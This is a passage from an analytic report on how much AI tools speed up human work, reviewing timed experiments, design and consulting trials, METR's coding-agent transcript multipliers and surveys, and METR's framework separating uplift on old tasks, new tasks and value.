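The multipliers from assigned tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much time AI saves in a normal job. Comparing easy and hard tasks within one experiment is more useful, because both kinds are artificial in the same way.

### Small tasks in easy and difficult versions

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* and *The efficiency-gain illusion* make this comparison directly. The same seven researchers wrote both, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first, but it used larger samples and changed some of the tasks.

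For the first paper, the researchers wrote 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes. The tasks covered four categories (finding information, processing it, following a procedure and creating content) and two levels of difficulty. For example, the easy version of one task was to name one Olympic medalist, and the difficult version was to name ten. The researchers randomly assigned 836 US adults to work alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and timed them without showing a clock. A separate sample of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take.

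People expected AI to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task, and they were too optimistic about both easy and difficult tasks. AI saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 49 seconds) and no detectable time on easy ones.

The first paper doesn't give the times without AI for each level, so the 26 seconds can't be converted to a multiplier. The second paper gives average times for the easy tasks and for all tasks. Half of its 24 tasks were easy, so the averages for the difficult half follow approximately:

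| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 60 seconds | 70 seconds | 0.86x |
| Difficult tasks | about 127 seconds | about 102 seconds | about 1.24x |
| All tasks | 94 seconds | 86 seconds | 1.09x |

The 25-second saving on difficult tasks is close to the 26 seconds in the first paper. The slowdown on easy tasks is statistically significant, but the small overall saving is not. People had predicted a multiplier of about 2.3 across all tasks.

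Accuracy was high with and without AI. Before comparing times, the researchers removed answers that were wrong, careless or irrelevant. In the first paper, they removed 6.3% of answers from people working alone and 4.0% from people with AI. In the second, they removed 4.7% and 2.3%. Neither paper reports these shares by difficulty, and the tasks were probably too easy to show whether success falls as work gets harder. The experiments therefore reproduce the larger multiplier on harder tasks seen in Anthropic's data, but not the lower success rate.

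"Difficult" also mostly meant more to read or write. In the second paper, AI made people significantly faster on six tasks, five of them difficult versions. The largest savings were 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on rewriting a rambling paragraph. But AI slowed people down by 41 seconds on another difficult version, which asked them to name the color that results from mixing six others. The answer is one word, so AI could save them little writing.

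In the first paper, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic puzzle, but those with AI took almost two minutes longer than those without it because GPT-4o's explanations were long and hard to follow.

### The fixed cost of asking

Using a chatbot doesn't take less time when the task is easier, because someone still has to write a prompt and read the reply, even to add 27 and 56. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people spent an average of 49 seconds on prompting and 38 seconds on the reply. A person who could do an easy task alone in a minute had little time to save.

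This cost can produce larger multipliers on longer tasks even if AI is no better at them. A straight line through the averages for easy and difficult tasks gives

A ≈ 41 seconds + 0.48 × H.

Apart from the 41 seconds, AI cuts the time by the same factor of about 2.1 at every length. The multiplier still rises with task length, because the 41 seconds become a smaller share of the total:

| Time without AI | Time with AI | Multiplier |
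|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70 seconds | 0.86x |
| 2 minutes | 99 seconds | 1.2x |
| 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 1.8x |
| 1 hour | 29 minutes | 2.0x |

On this line, AI starts to save time when a task takes about 80 seconds. The last two rows go far beyond the data and only illustrate the arithmetic. They suggest that the fixed cost matters a lot for tasks of a minute or two and very little for tasks of an hour.

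The fixed overhead of 41 seconds matters for longer tasks when the AI is very fast. If the AI would be 20 times as fast without it, the multiplier would be about 16 on a one-hour task and 19 on a three-hour task. The overhead can also be much longer at work, since people may have to find files and explain the background before the AI can start.

People who pasted the instructions into the chat took 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own prompts. People chose whether to paste, so pasting may not explain the whole difference.

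The people assigned to AI in this experiment had to send at least one prompt. At work, they could avoid the slowdown by skipping the chatbot for tasks that take a few seconds. To find out whether people do this, the researchers let another 498 participants choose whether to use AI. These participants used it on 57% of the difficult tasks and 38% of the easy ones. More than half used it to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody in a separate sample had said they would.

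People therefore favor AI for harder tasks, but they also use it for some tasks where it saves no time. One reason may be that AI makes work feel easier. People reported less effort with AI on most tasks, including some where it saved no time. Another reason may be habit. In a third experiment, people assigned to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while people who had first worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Real chat records probably also contain many small requests with multipliers near or below 1, although a model's time estimates from the transcripts might not show this.

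### A trial of AI design tools

The results are less clear-cut for longer tasks. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written requests. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

The trial had 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but usually do less design work. Chance decided which half of each group could use Figma Make. The others edited the design by hand. Everyone attempted the same three changes to a social media app, in the same order, and had to match a picture of the finished design:

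| | Average time | Participants who finished | Designers' saving with AI | Managers' saving with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the app to dark mode | 11 minutes | 93% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Add an option to a settings menu | 10 minutes | 91% | Not significant | 4.6 minutes |
| Create a comment panel that opens on a click | 26 minutes | 73% | 7.7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All three | 47 minutes | | 7.5 minutes | 22.8 minutes |

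Among people who finished, AI cut the total time by 27%, a 1.37x speed-up. Giving the three tasks equal weight reduces the saving to 20%, or 1.25x, because AI saved most on the longest task. The paper's headline result is the 20% figure.

For both professions together, the multiplier was highest on the comment panel, at about 1.47. That looks like the pattern in Anthropic's data, but the professions differed. According to the paper's summary, managers saved time on the less complex tasks and designers only on the most complex one. However, its figures show that managers also saved time on the most complex task, about twice as much as designers did. The professions differed most clearly on the settings menu, where managers saved time and designers had no detectable saving.

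The multiplier differed between the two professions on the same tasks, so it may depend on how difficult a task is for the person doing it. Participants rated each task from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy). Designers rated the first two tasks above 5 and the comment panel 4.2, while managers rated all three tasks 4.3 or lower. All the significant time savings on single tasks were on tasks that the group had rated 4.3 or lower. This fits the first METR trial, in which AI slowed developers down more on work they knew well.

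The evidence for this is thin because each profession had only 25 people with AI and 25 without. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that the difference between managers and designers on the settings menu could be due to chance, though the difference in their total savings is less likely to be.

### Counting only the people who finished

Those savings count only people who finished, and AI changed who finished. Access to Figma Make raised managers' completion rate on the comment panel by 38 percentage points, from roughly 37% to 75%. The managers who finished without it were probably among the fastest, so the trial may compare the fastest third of the managers without AI with three-quarters of those who had it. That would make the measured multiplier too small. The same bias arises when METR's developers give up on a long job because they can't use AI.

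The measured multiplier can also be too large. Suppose four managers would need 25, 35, 50 and 70 minutes by hand, and AI saves nobody any time, but the two slower managers get stuck using it and give up. The average time among those who finish is 45 minutes by hand and 30 with AI, so the measured multiplier is 1.5. For managers on the comment panel, the measured multiplier is more likely to be too small, because AI helped more of them finish. The direction of the error is less clear for designers, whose estimated completion rates on the first two tasks were 7 and 11 points lower with AI, though neither difference was statistically significant.

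Even with AI, people finished the comment panel less often than the two easier tasks, so chat data, which only cover work done with AI, would show success falling with difficulty. But AI raised the completion rate most on the comment panel, so a low success rate with AI doesn't mean that people would have done better without it.

### Analysis and multi-step work

In another trial, AI helped less with more complex tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 AI models on professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average.

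Merali paid $15 for each acceptable task, so base earnings per minute measure speed. They rose from $0.69 without AI to $1.24 with it, a factor of about 1.8. Experts also graded the work done with AI 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

Most of the gain came from analysis and writing, where AI added $0.83 per minute. On tasks with several steps in other software, it added $0.18 per minute, which was not distinguishable from zero. In these tasks, people had to, for example, make a project chart in a spreadsheet and email it, or extract information from several PDFs of more than 100 pages and run statistical tests on it.

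AI may have helped less with these tasks because of how participants had to use it, rather than because the tasks had more steps. Participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so they had to move material between the chat and their other programs. A current agent that can open the files itself would avoid much of this work. Merali notes that the setup may understate what the models could do. In the Figma trial, where the AI was part of the design software, the task with the most steps had the largest saving.

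### Earlier trials

The first trials of chatbots and coding assistants mostly found that people worked faster, but the results for quality were more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarizes several of these trials. Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers finished an assigned task 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. If that means they took 55.8% less time, they worked about 2.3 times as fast. Noy and Zhang found gains in professional writing the same year. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks and found that GPT-4 made them consistently and much faster, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with three office tasks in which ChatGPT helped most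 on a reading task that was complex but had clear answers.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2023, describes a trial with consultants from Boston Consulting Group. The researchers deliberately included a task that AI would do badly. The title refers to the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

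The trial randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on launching a new shoe. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet for this case suggested the wrong brand to anyone who overlooked details in a set of interviews, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

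| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Shoe launch: multiplier | | 1.38x | 1.29x |
| Brand case: time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: multiplier | | 1.22x | 1.44x |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |

On the shoe tasks, AI also raised the scores that graders gave the consultants by 30% to 34%. On the brand case, it sped the consultants up by a similar factor but led more of them to the wrong answer, so readers can't tell from the speed-ups alone which task AI did badly.

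The brand case wasn't especially hard for people, since 84% of the consultants without AI got it right. The researchers had designed both sets of tasks to be similarly complex. Success with AI can therefore be low because a task suits the model poorly, even if people don't find the task hard.

The group with the guide was both the fastest and the least accurate on the brand case. So a larger speed-up can accompany a lower success rate even when everyone is assigned the same task. The researchers think the consultants relied too heavily on the AI's output, which would save time but let its mistakes through.

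Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives the time spent per correct answer. This was about 45 minutes for the consultants without AI and 44 minutes for both groups with it. By this measure, the speed-up multipliers of 1.22 and 1.44 almost disappear, even before counting any harm from the wrong advice.

A client might also have trouble spotting wrong advice. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness, and AI raised those scores for wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

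The researchers built this single case to mislead a model from 2023, and newer models may well solve it. The trial measures how much damage such a task can do, but not how often consultants face one in their normal work.

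## Multipliers from coding-agent transcripts

Experiments with assigned tasks have to be short, and many developers now refuse to work without AI. Transcripts from coding agents avoid both problems because they record people's normal work. In a February 2026 note for METR, Amy Deng tested whether transcripts could be a cheap alternative to trials. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of METR's technical staff.

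Deng calculated a multiplier for each person on each day, defined as in Anthropic's study of chatbot conversations, but measured both times differently.

### Counting the person's time

The length of a session is a poor measure of the time someone spends on it. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, waits for the user's next message made up 92.3% of the time sessions were open. Some sessions stayed open for days.

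Deng instead counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 count as 20 minutes, because the first two share a window. This rule counts a message that took 20 seconds to type as ten minutes, but it doesn't count a half-hour spent reading code between messages.

In *TraceLab*, one in ten waits lasted more than 20.6 minutes, long enough to contain a whole window without a message. The user may have been checking the agent's work or taking a break. If they were checking, the window method undercounts the time spent with AI and so overstates the multiplier.

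### Failed, abandoned and set-up work

For the time without AI, GPT-4o first summarised each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5, which Deng calls the judge, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce only the net successful output. The judge had to give zero hours to:

- work that the user rejected
- work on a request that the user dropped in favour of another
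- setting up and managing agents, even if it succeeded
- explanations of code that the agent had written in the same session
- fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced

The person's time on all of this still counts as time with AI. In this invented example, that makes a large difference:

| One day's work | Time without AI, all output | Time without AI, net output | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
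| Feature the user accepts | 3 hours | 3 hours | 40 minutes |
| Feature the user rejects | 2 hours | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Plan the user drops | 1 hour | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Setting up agents | 1 hour | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Total | 7 hours | 3 hours | 100 minutes |
| Multiplier | 4.2x | 1.8x | |

Anthropic's chatbot study counted everything the assistant did, so a failed attempt could increase the estimated time without AI. Under Deng's method, a failed attempt can only lower the multiplier. If all attempts are about the same size, Deng's method gives p × m, which is also the rule for people who retry until the AI succeeds.

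The method doesn't count work that people do by hand after giving up on the agent. If the user in the example writes the rejected feature in two hours, the day's output is worth five hours and takes three hours and 40 minutes. The multiplier is then 1.4, but the transcripts would still give 1.8.

Giving failures zero hours may also underestimate the time saved, since a rejected attempt can contain useful code and agents set up in January can save time in February. But the judge counts work as successful if the user moves on without complaining, so work with unnoticed mistakes gets full credit. It also assesses each transcript separately, so if someone redoes failed work in a new session, it may count both attempts.

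*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex. A model estimated from the text of users' requests how long each task would take a person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. People were clearly asking for much larger pieces of work, but because the estimates use requests rather than results, the figures would be the same if the agent had failed at every task.

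### Results for seven people

Deng's estimates run from 2.1x to 11.6x. Allowing for variation between each person's days widens the range to about 1.5x to 13x.

| Person | Multiplier | Average main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 |
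| E | 3.3x | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 |

Person A accounts for about half of the hours in the table, so an average weighted by hours depends heavily on that one person. The weighted average multiplier is about 8x, or 4.4x without A. The median is 3.9x.

A's multiplier implies an implausible amount of work if we read it literally. Working at 11.6 times the normal speed for 11.3 hours a day, A would have done work each day that takes about 130 hours without AI. Over 26 days, that adds up to more than a year and a half of full-time work. Deng doesn't believe the staff were this much more productive, and calls the multipliers a soft upper bound on the true gain.

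### Why the estimates are probably too high

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting code changes and issues. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83.

That looks much better than the 0.46 to 0.48 Claude achieved on JIRA tickets, but the two tests aren't equivalent. The tickets had records of how long the work took, while Deng compared the judge with people's guesses about how long the work would have taken by hand.

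In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was higher than the person's. Averaging over thousands of transcripts would largely cancel out random errors, but not errors in the same direction. If the judge's estimates were all twice the true times, A's multiplier would be 5.8 and G's would be about 1.1.

Several staff members also estimated at the end of a day how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All their estimates were below Deng's central estimates, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI sped them up. If the staff made the same mistake, the true multipliers are even lower than they estimated.

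The multipliers are probably also too high because METR's staff specialise in many of these tasks and use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

The bound is soft because some errors could make the true speed-up higher than the bound. For example, someone might use a chatbot for two hours of non-coding work and get a much larger speed-up there. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

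### Several agents at once

A person can start one agent on a job and turn to another while the first is working. Deng counts each ten-minute window once, even if the person types in several sessions during it.

Suppose someone gives three agents a one-hour job each in the same 10-minute window and checks all the results in a second window. They spend 20 minutes on three hours of work, so the multiplier is 9. If they handled the jobs one after another, with two windows for each, they would spend an hour and the multiplier would be 3. Counting shared windows only once is right if the aim is to measure the person's time.

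People who ran more agents at once tended to have larger multipliers. A averaged 2.32 main agents (those A dealt with directly), while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. But this alone probably doesn't explain A's lead, because dividing each multiplier by the number of main agents still leaves 5.0 for A and 2.0 for G.

A also worked differently. A wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more without help. A also often had more than ten terminal sessions open. Long, well-specified jobs make it easier to run agents in parallel and need fewer messages per hour of work. The data can't separate these effects.

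A's largest multiplier for a single transcript was 196x. The user typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes. The user's time was counted as only four minutes, because Deng's calculation for single transcripts divides each window among the sessions active in it. Other very large multipliers came from big coding jobs that started from an existing plan, and the time spent writing that plan may be in another transcript or in none. These extreme cases don't seem to raise A's average much, since A's mean and median multipliers per transcript were fairly close.

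Few people outside AI companies worked like A in mid-2026. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents people ran at once during a week in June. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point.

METR's first trial had developers work on one issue at a time, so Deng thinks it may have understated what AI can do for people who run several agents. But the extra jobs may be less valuable, and supervising them can be tiring. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey-based case study, 31% of technical users said agents increased their mental load and 51% said agents reduced it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Users' answers about mental load had almost no correlation with the hours they said they had saved.

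### Time spent without an agent

Claude Code transcripts leave out meetings, reading and everything else people do without the agent. In Deng's example of a researcher who spends half the day in meetings, a multiplier of 4 for coding falls to 2.5 for the whole day.

The same calculation gives much smaller multipliers for most of METR's staff. If they work eight-hour days and AI doesn't speed up anything outside Claude Code, B's multiplier falls from 6.3 to 3.7, D's from 3.9 to 1.7 and G's from 2.1 to 1.2. D and G also used Claude Code on only 11 days, so their multipliers for the whole month would be lower still. A's multiplier doesn't fall, because A used Claude Code for more than eight hours a day.

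An individual's transcripts also leave out time that colleagues spend on the results. If someone finishes a four-hour job in one hour, their multiplier is 4. If a colleague then needs an extra half-hour to review the code, the multiplier for the two of them is 2.7. This extra time may be growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company as staff produce more code.

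In the same article, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged (added to the shared version of a program) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a METR note, argues that the increase still implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

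The result depends on how much of the job is coding. If people keep dividing their time as before (σ = 1), eight times as much code doubles total output when coding is a third of the work, but raises it by only about 50% when coding is a fifth.

### Counting only merged code

By November 22, 2026, METR had not listed another transcript-based estimate of time saved among its notes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since adapted Deng's method to code that developers merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. This is a stricter test of whether the work was useful, because it excludes code that nobody accepted.

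Epoch AI had three models estimate how long one engineer would need to write each change without AI, took the median, and added up the hours for each contributor on each day. Among the 41 core contributors it focused on, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 had merged work estimated at 24 hours or more, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% is based on only about two days out of 101, so the rise from 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025 is better evidence of growth.

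These amounts are much smaller than A's 130 hours a day. On about three-quarters of their days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors merged less than 12 hours' worth of work. The comparison is loose, because the judge in METR's study also credited plans, explanations and unmerged code. But it suggests that the choice of what to count as output has a large effect.

Epoch AI doesn't know how long the contributors worked, so it can't calculate a multiplier. For someone who worked eight hours, 24 hours of merged output would be a multiplier of 3. The three models' estimates matched closely on which changes were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

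### Expertise and success

The multipliers above depend on how often agents succeed, which varies with the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

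Claude also judged whether the user had accomplished what they set out to do. A success counted as verified only if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

| | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
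| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

These rates compare sessions that had the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and whose users had the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. Knowing the subject seems to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%.

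Multipliers depend on which of the two measures of success is used. If all sessions were the same size, counting every session with at least partial success would credit intermediate and expert users with about three times as much work as counting only verified successes.

Expertise may also affect how much time people spend. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Most of that gap reflects differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, among other things, each of the four steps from novice to expert increased actions by 9% and output by 13%. Over all four steps, that comes to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output. More output per prompt saves the user time only if the output is useful.

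The expertise ratings depend partly on how the session went, because one signal Claude used was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone whose session goes badly may therefore look like a novice, which would exaggerate the effect of expertise.

The study's main text gives no times with or without AI, so it can't show whether experts have larger multipliers. It also doesn't report success by difficulty. It estimates each task's value from freelance prices, mainly to compare tasks with one another over time. The average value rose by 27% over the seven months, and success rates in coding sessions also rose. Better models could explain both increases, so people can take on more valuable work over time without failing more often.

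In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. A session counts as a success if Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

In one of these problems, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, the multiplier is 8 to 12 if the engineer watched the whole time, and higher if they did something else during that time.

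A higher success rate makes multipliers of this size much more useful. If people had to redo every failure by hand, a multiplier of 10 would fall to an effective 1.2 at a 26% success rate and 2.9 at 76%. The true values are probably higher, because Anthropic's measure also counts a session as unsuccessful when the agent needed only a quick correction.

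## From faster tasks to more valuable work

AI can succeed at a task and save days of work without producing much of value. Person A's transcripts at METR contained about 130 hours' worth of work per day, but A might never have started much of it without agents. In a note from May 2026, METR shows that a person's multiplier can be very large while the value of their work rises only slightly.

### Three kinds of uplift

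Uplift is the gain in productivity due to AI. METR calls the tasks someone would do on a normal day without AI their old tasks. Their new tasks are the ones they choose once AI is available, including any they still do by hand. It then defines three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the new tasks.
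- **Uplift in value** is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work without it.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work.

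| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at 30 minutes each |

The old tasks take eight hours without AI and six with it, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI and take eight with it, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. This value rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

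METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three measures always come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

The lower limit holds because the engineer could do more of the old tasks. Those tasks take six hours with AI, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of each, which would be worth 33% more. An engineer who picks a different mix must find it at least as valuable.

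The upper limit follows from what the engineer chose before AI. In eight hours without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new tasks, but chose the old ones instead. The old tasks must therefore be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new ones, so the value of the work can't have risen by more than 50%.

This reasoning assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more. Cunningham and Whitfill give the formal version. Their proof comes from the economics of price indices, where the same limits apply to the cost of living.

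The gap between the limits widens as the multiplier grows. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to complete four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day, and now completes four of each.

| | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
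| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The engineer's work became 2.24 times as valuable, but timing the new tasks would suggest that productivity tripled. The measures differ only when people change their mix of tasks. If documents and pull requests were useful only in equal numbers, the engineer would go from 1.33 of each per day to four of each, and all three measures would be +200%.

Most multipliers from real use cover new tasks, because chat and agent transcripts record what people chose to do with AI and leave out the slower work they did without it. METR's trials probably fall between old and new tasks, because developers listed their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI on them. The researcher who splits the day between coding and meetings has an uplift of 1.6x on old tasks and 2.5x on new ones. Under METR's square-root rule, the uplift in value is 2x.

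### Cadillac tasks

The gap is widest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these Cadillac tasks, after Cunningham's comparison of AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota and leaves other cars' prices unchanged. Someone who would have bought the Toyota now buys the Cadillac, but hasn't saved what a Cadillac used to cost.

Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, a multiplier of about 100. Counting the reviews at their by-hand time, Cunningham does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If Cunningham did no such reviews before, the uplift on old tasks is zero. From timing alone, we can tell only that a review is worth at least five minutes of other work, or Cunningham wouldn't ask for it, and less than eight hours, or Cunningham would have done it by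 hand.

Knowing what people did when a task took an intermediate amount of time helps in estimating the gain from AI. Suppose an app takes 100 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and someone now builds ten. The new-task measure gives a saving of 990 hours. If the same person would have built none at five hours each, each app is worth less than five hours of their time, so the gain is under four hours per app, or under 40 hours in total. One co-author of the formal note began building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make the apps worthwhile.

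Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so presumably nobody had thought it worth that much of an engineer's time. The fixes may still be very useful to customers, but four years of an engineer's time is closer to an upper limit on their value than an estimate of it.

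Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. They have no data to distinguish this from the simpler explanation that workers overestimate their speed-up.

### When the order can reverse

The inequality can fail if people misjudge where AI helps. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and switches to six hours on documents and two on pull requests. The engineer now produces six documents and four pull requests a day, which would take ten hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on old tasks, and the value rises by only 22%.

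Mistakes like this are plausible, since developers in METR's first trial used AI on most of the issues where they were allowed to, even though it slowed them down on average. METR says the order might also reverse if people spend time on AI now to learn skills that will be useful later, or if their employers don't reward them for choosing the most valuable work. The measures also depend on where one task ends and another begins, which is often a matter of opinion.

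### A survey of speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. To assess value, METR asked, among other things, how long they would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

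The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to exceed value, but by a larger margin. For example, an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand has an uplift of 3.9x on new tasks, even if the website hardly matters to the research.

These are impressions, and people's impressions of AI have been wrong before. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. Developers in METR's first trial, in early 2025, believed AI was speeding them up by close to 1.3x, but the measured multiplier was 0.84, meaning AI slowed them down.

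The sample is also unlikely to be typical. METR found most participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more careful or led them to overcorrect.

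METR took a closer look at the seven people who gave an answer of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions:

- Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two described results that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity or speed more than value.
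- Two gave too little information to judge.

This was an informal check of the most extreme answers, so it provides little evidence about the median. METR considers averages of this size plausible, but thinks people might give lower answers if they spent longer on the question.

Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March 2026 produced a higher figure. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The question was about old tasks, so if the answers were accurate, the value of their work should have risen at least fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR suspects that people answering such polls have their new tasks in mind.

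Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a more demanding reading of the claim, in which Anthropic would have to value having the AI as much as having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour.

### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate value from output instead of opinions. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and asked how much more research this implies. The model uses four quantities:

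- C is the factor by which code output rose, here 8.
- w is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses one half, which is roughly the median of what people said they found reasonable.
- m is the speed-up multiplier for coding.
- U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises.

Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding, that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and that researchers divide their time in the best way. If they keep spending half their time on code (σ = 1), then

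U = C^w = √8 ≈ 2.83.

For other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, the model has two equations:

U = (w × m^(σ−1) + 1 − w)^(1/(σ−1))

C = m^σ / U^(σ−1)

C and m differ because researchers move their time when coding gets faster. For each σ, Kwa finds the multiplier that would produce eight times as much code, and from it the total output:

| σ | Coding multiplier | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
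|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
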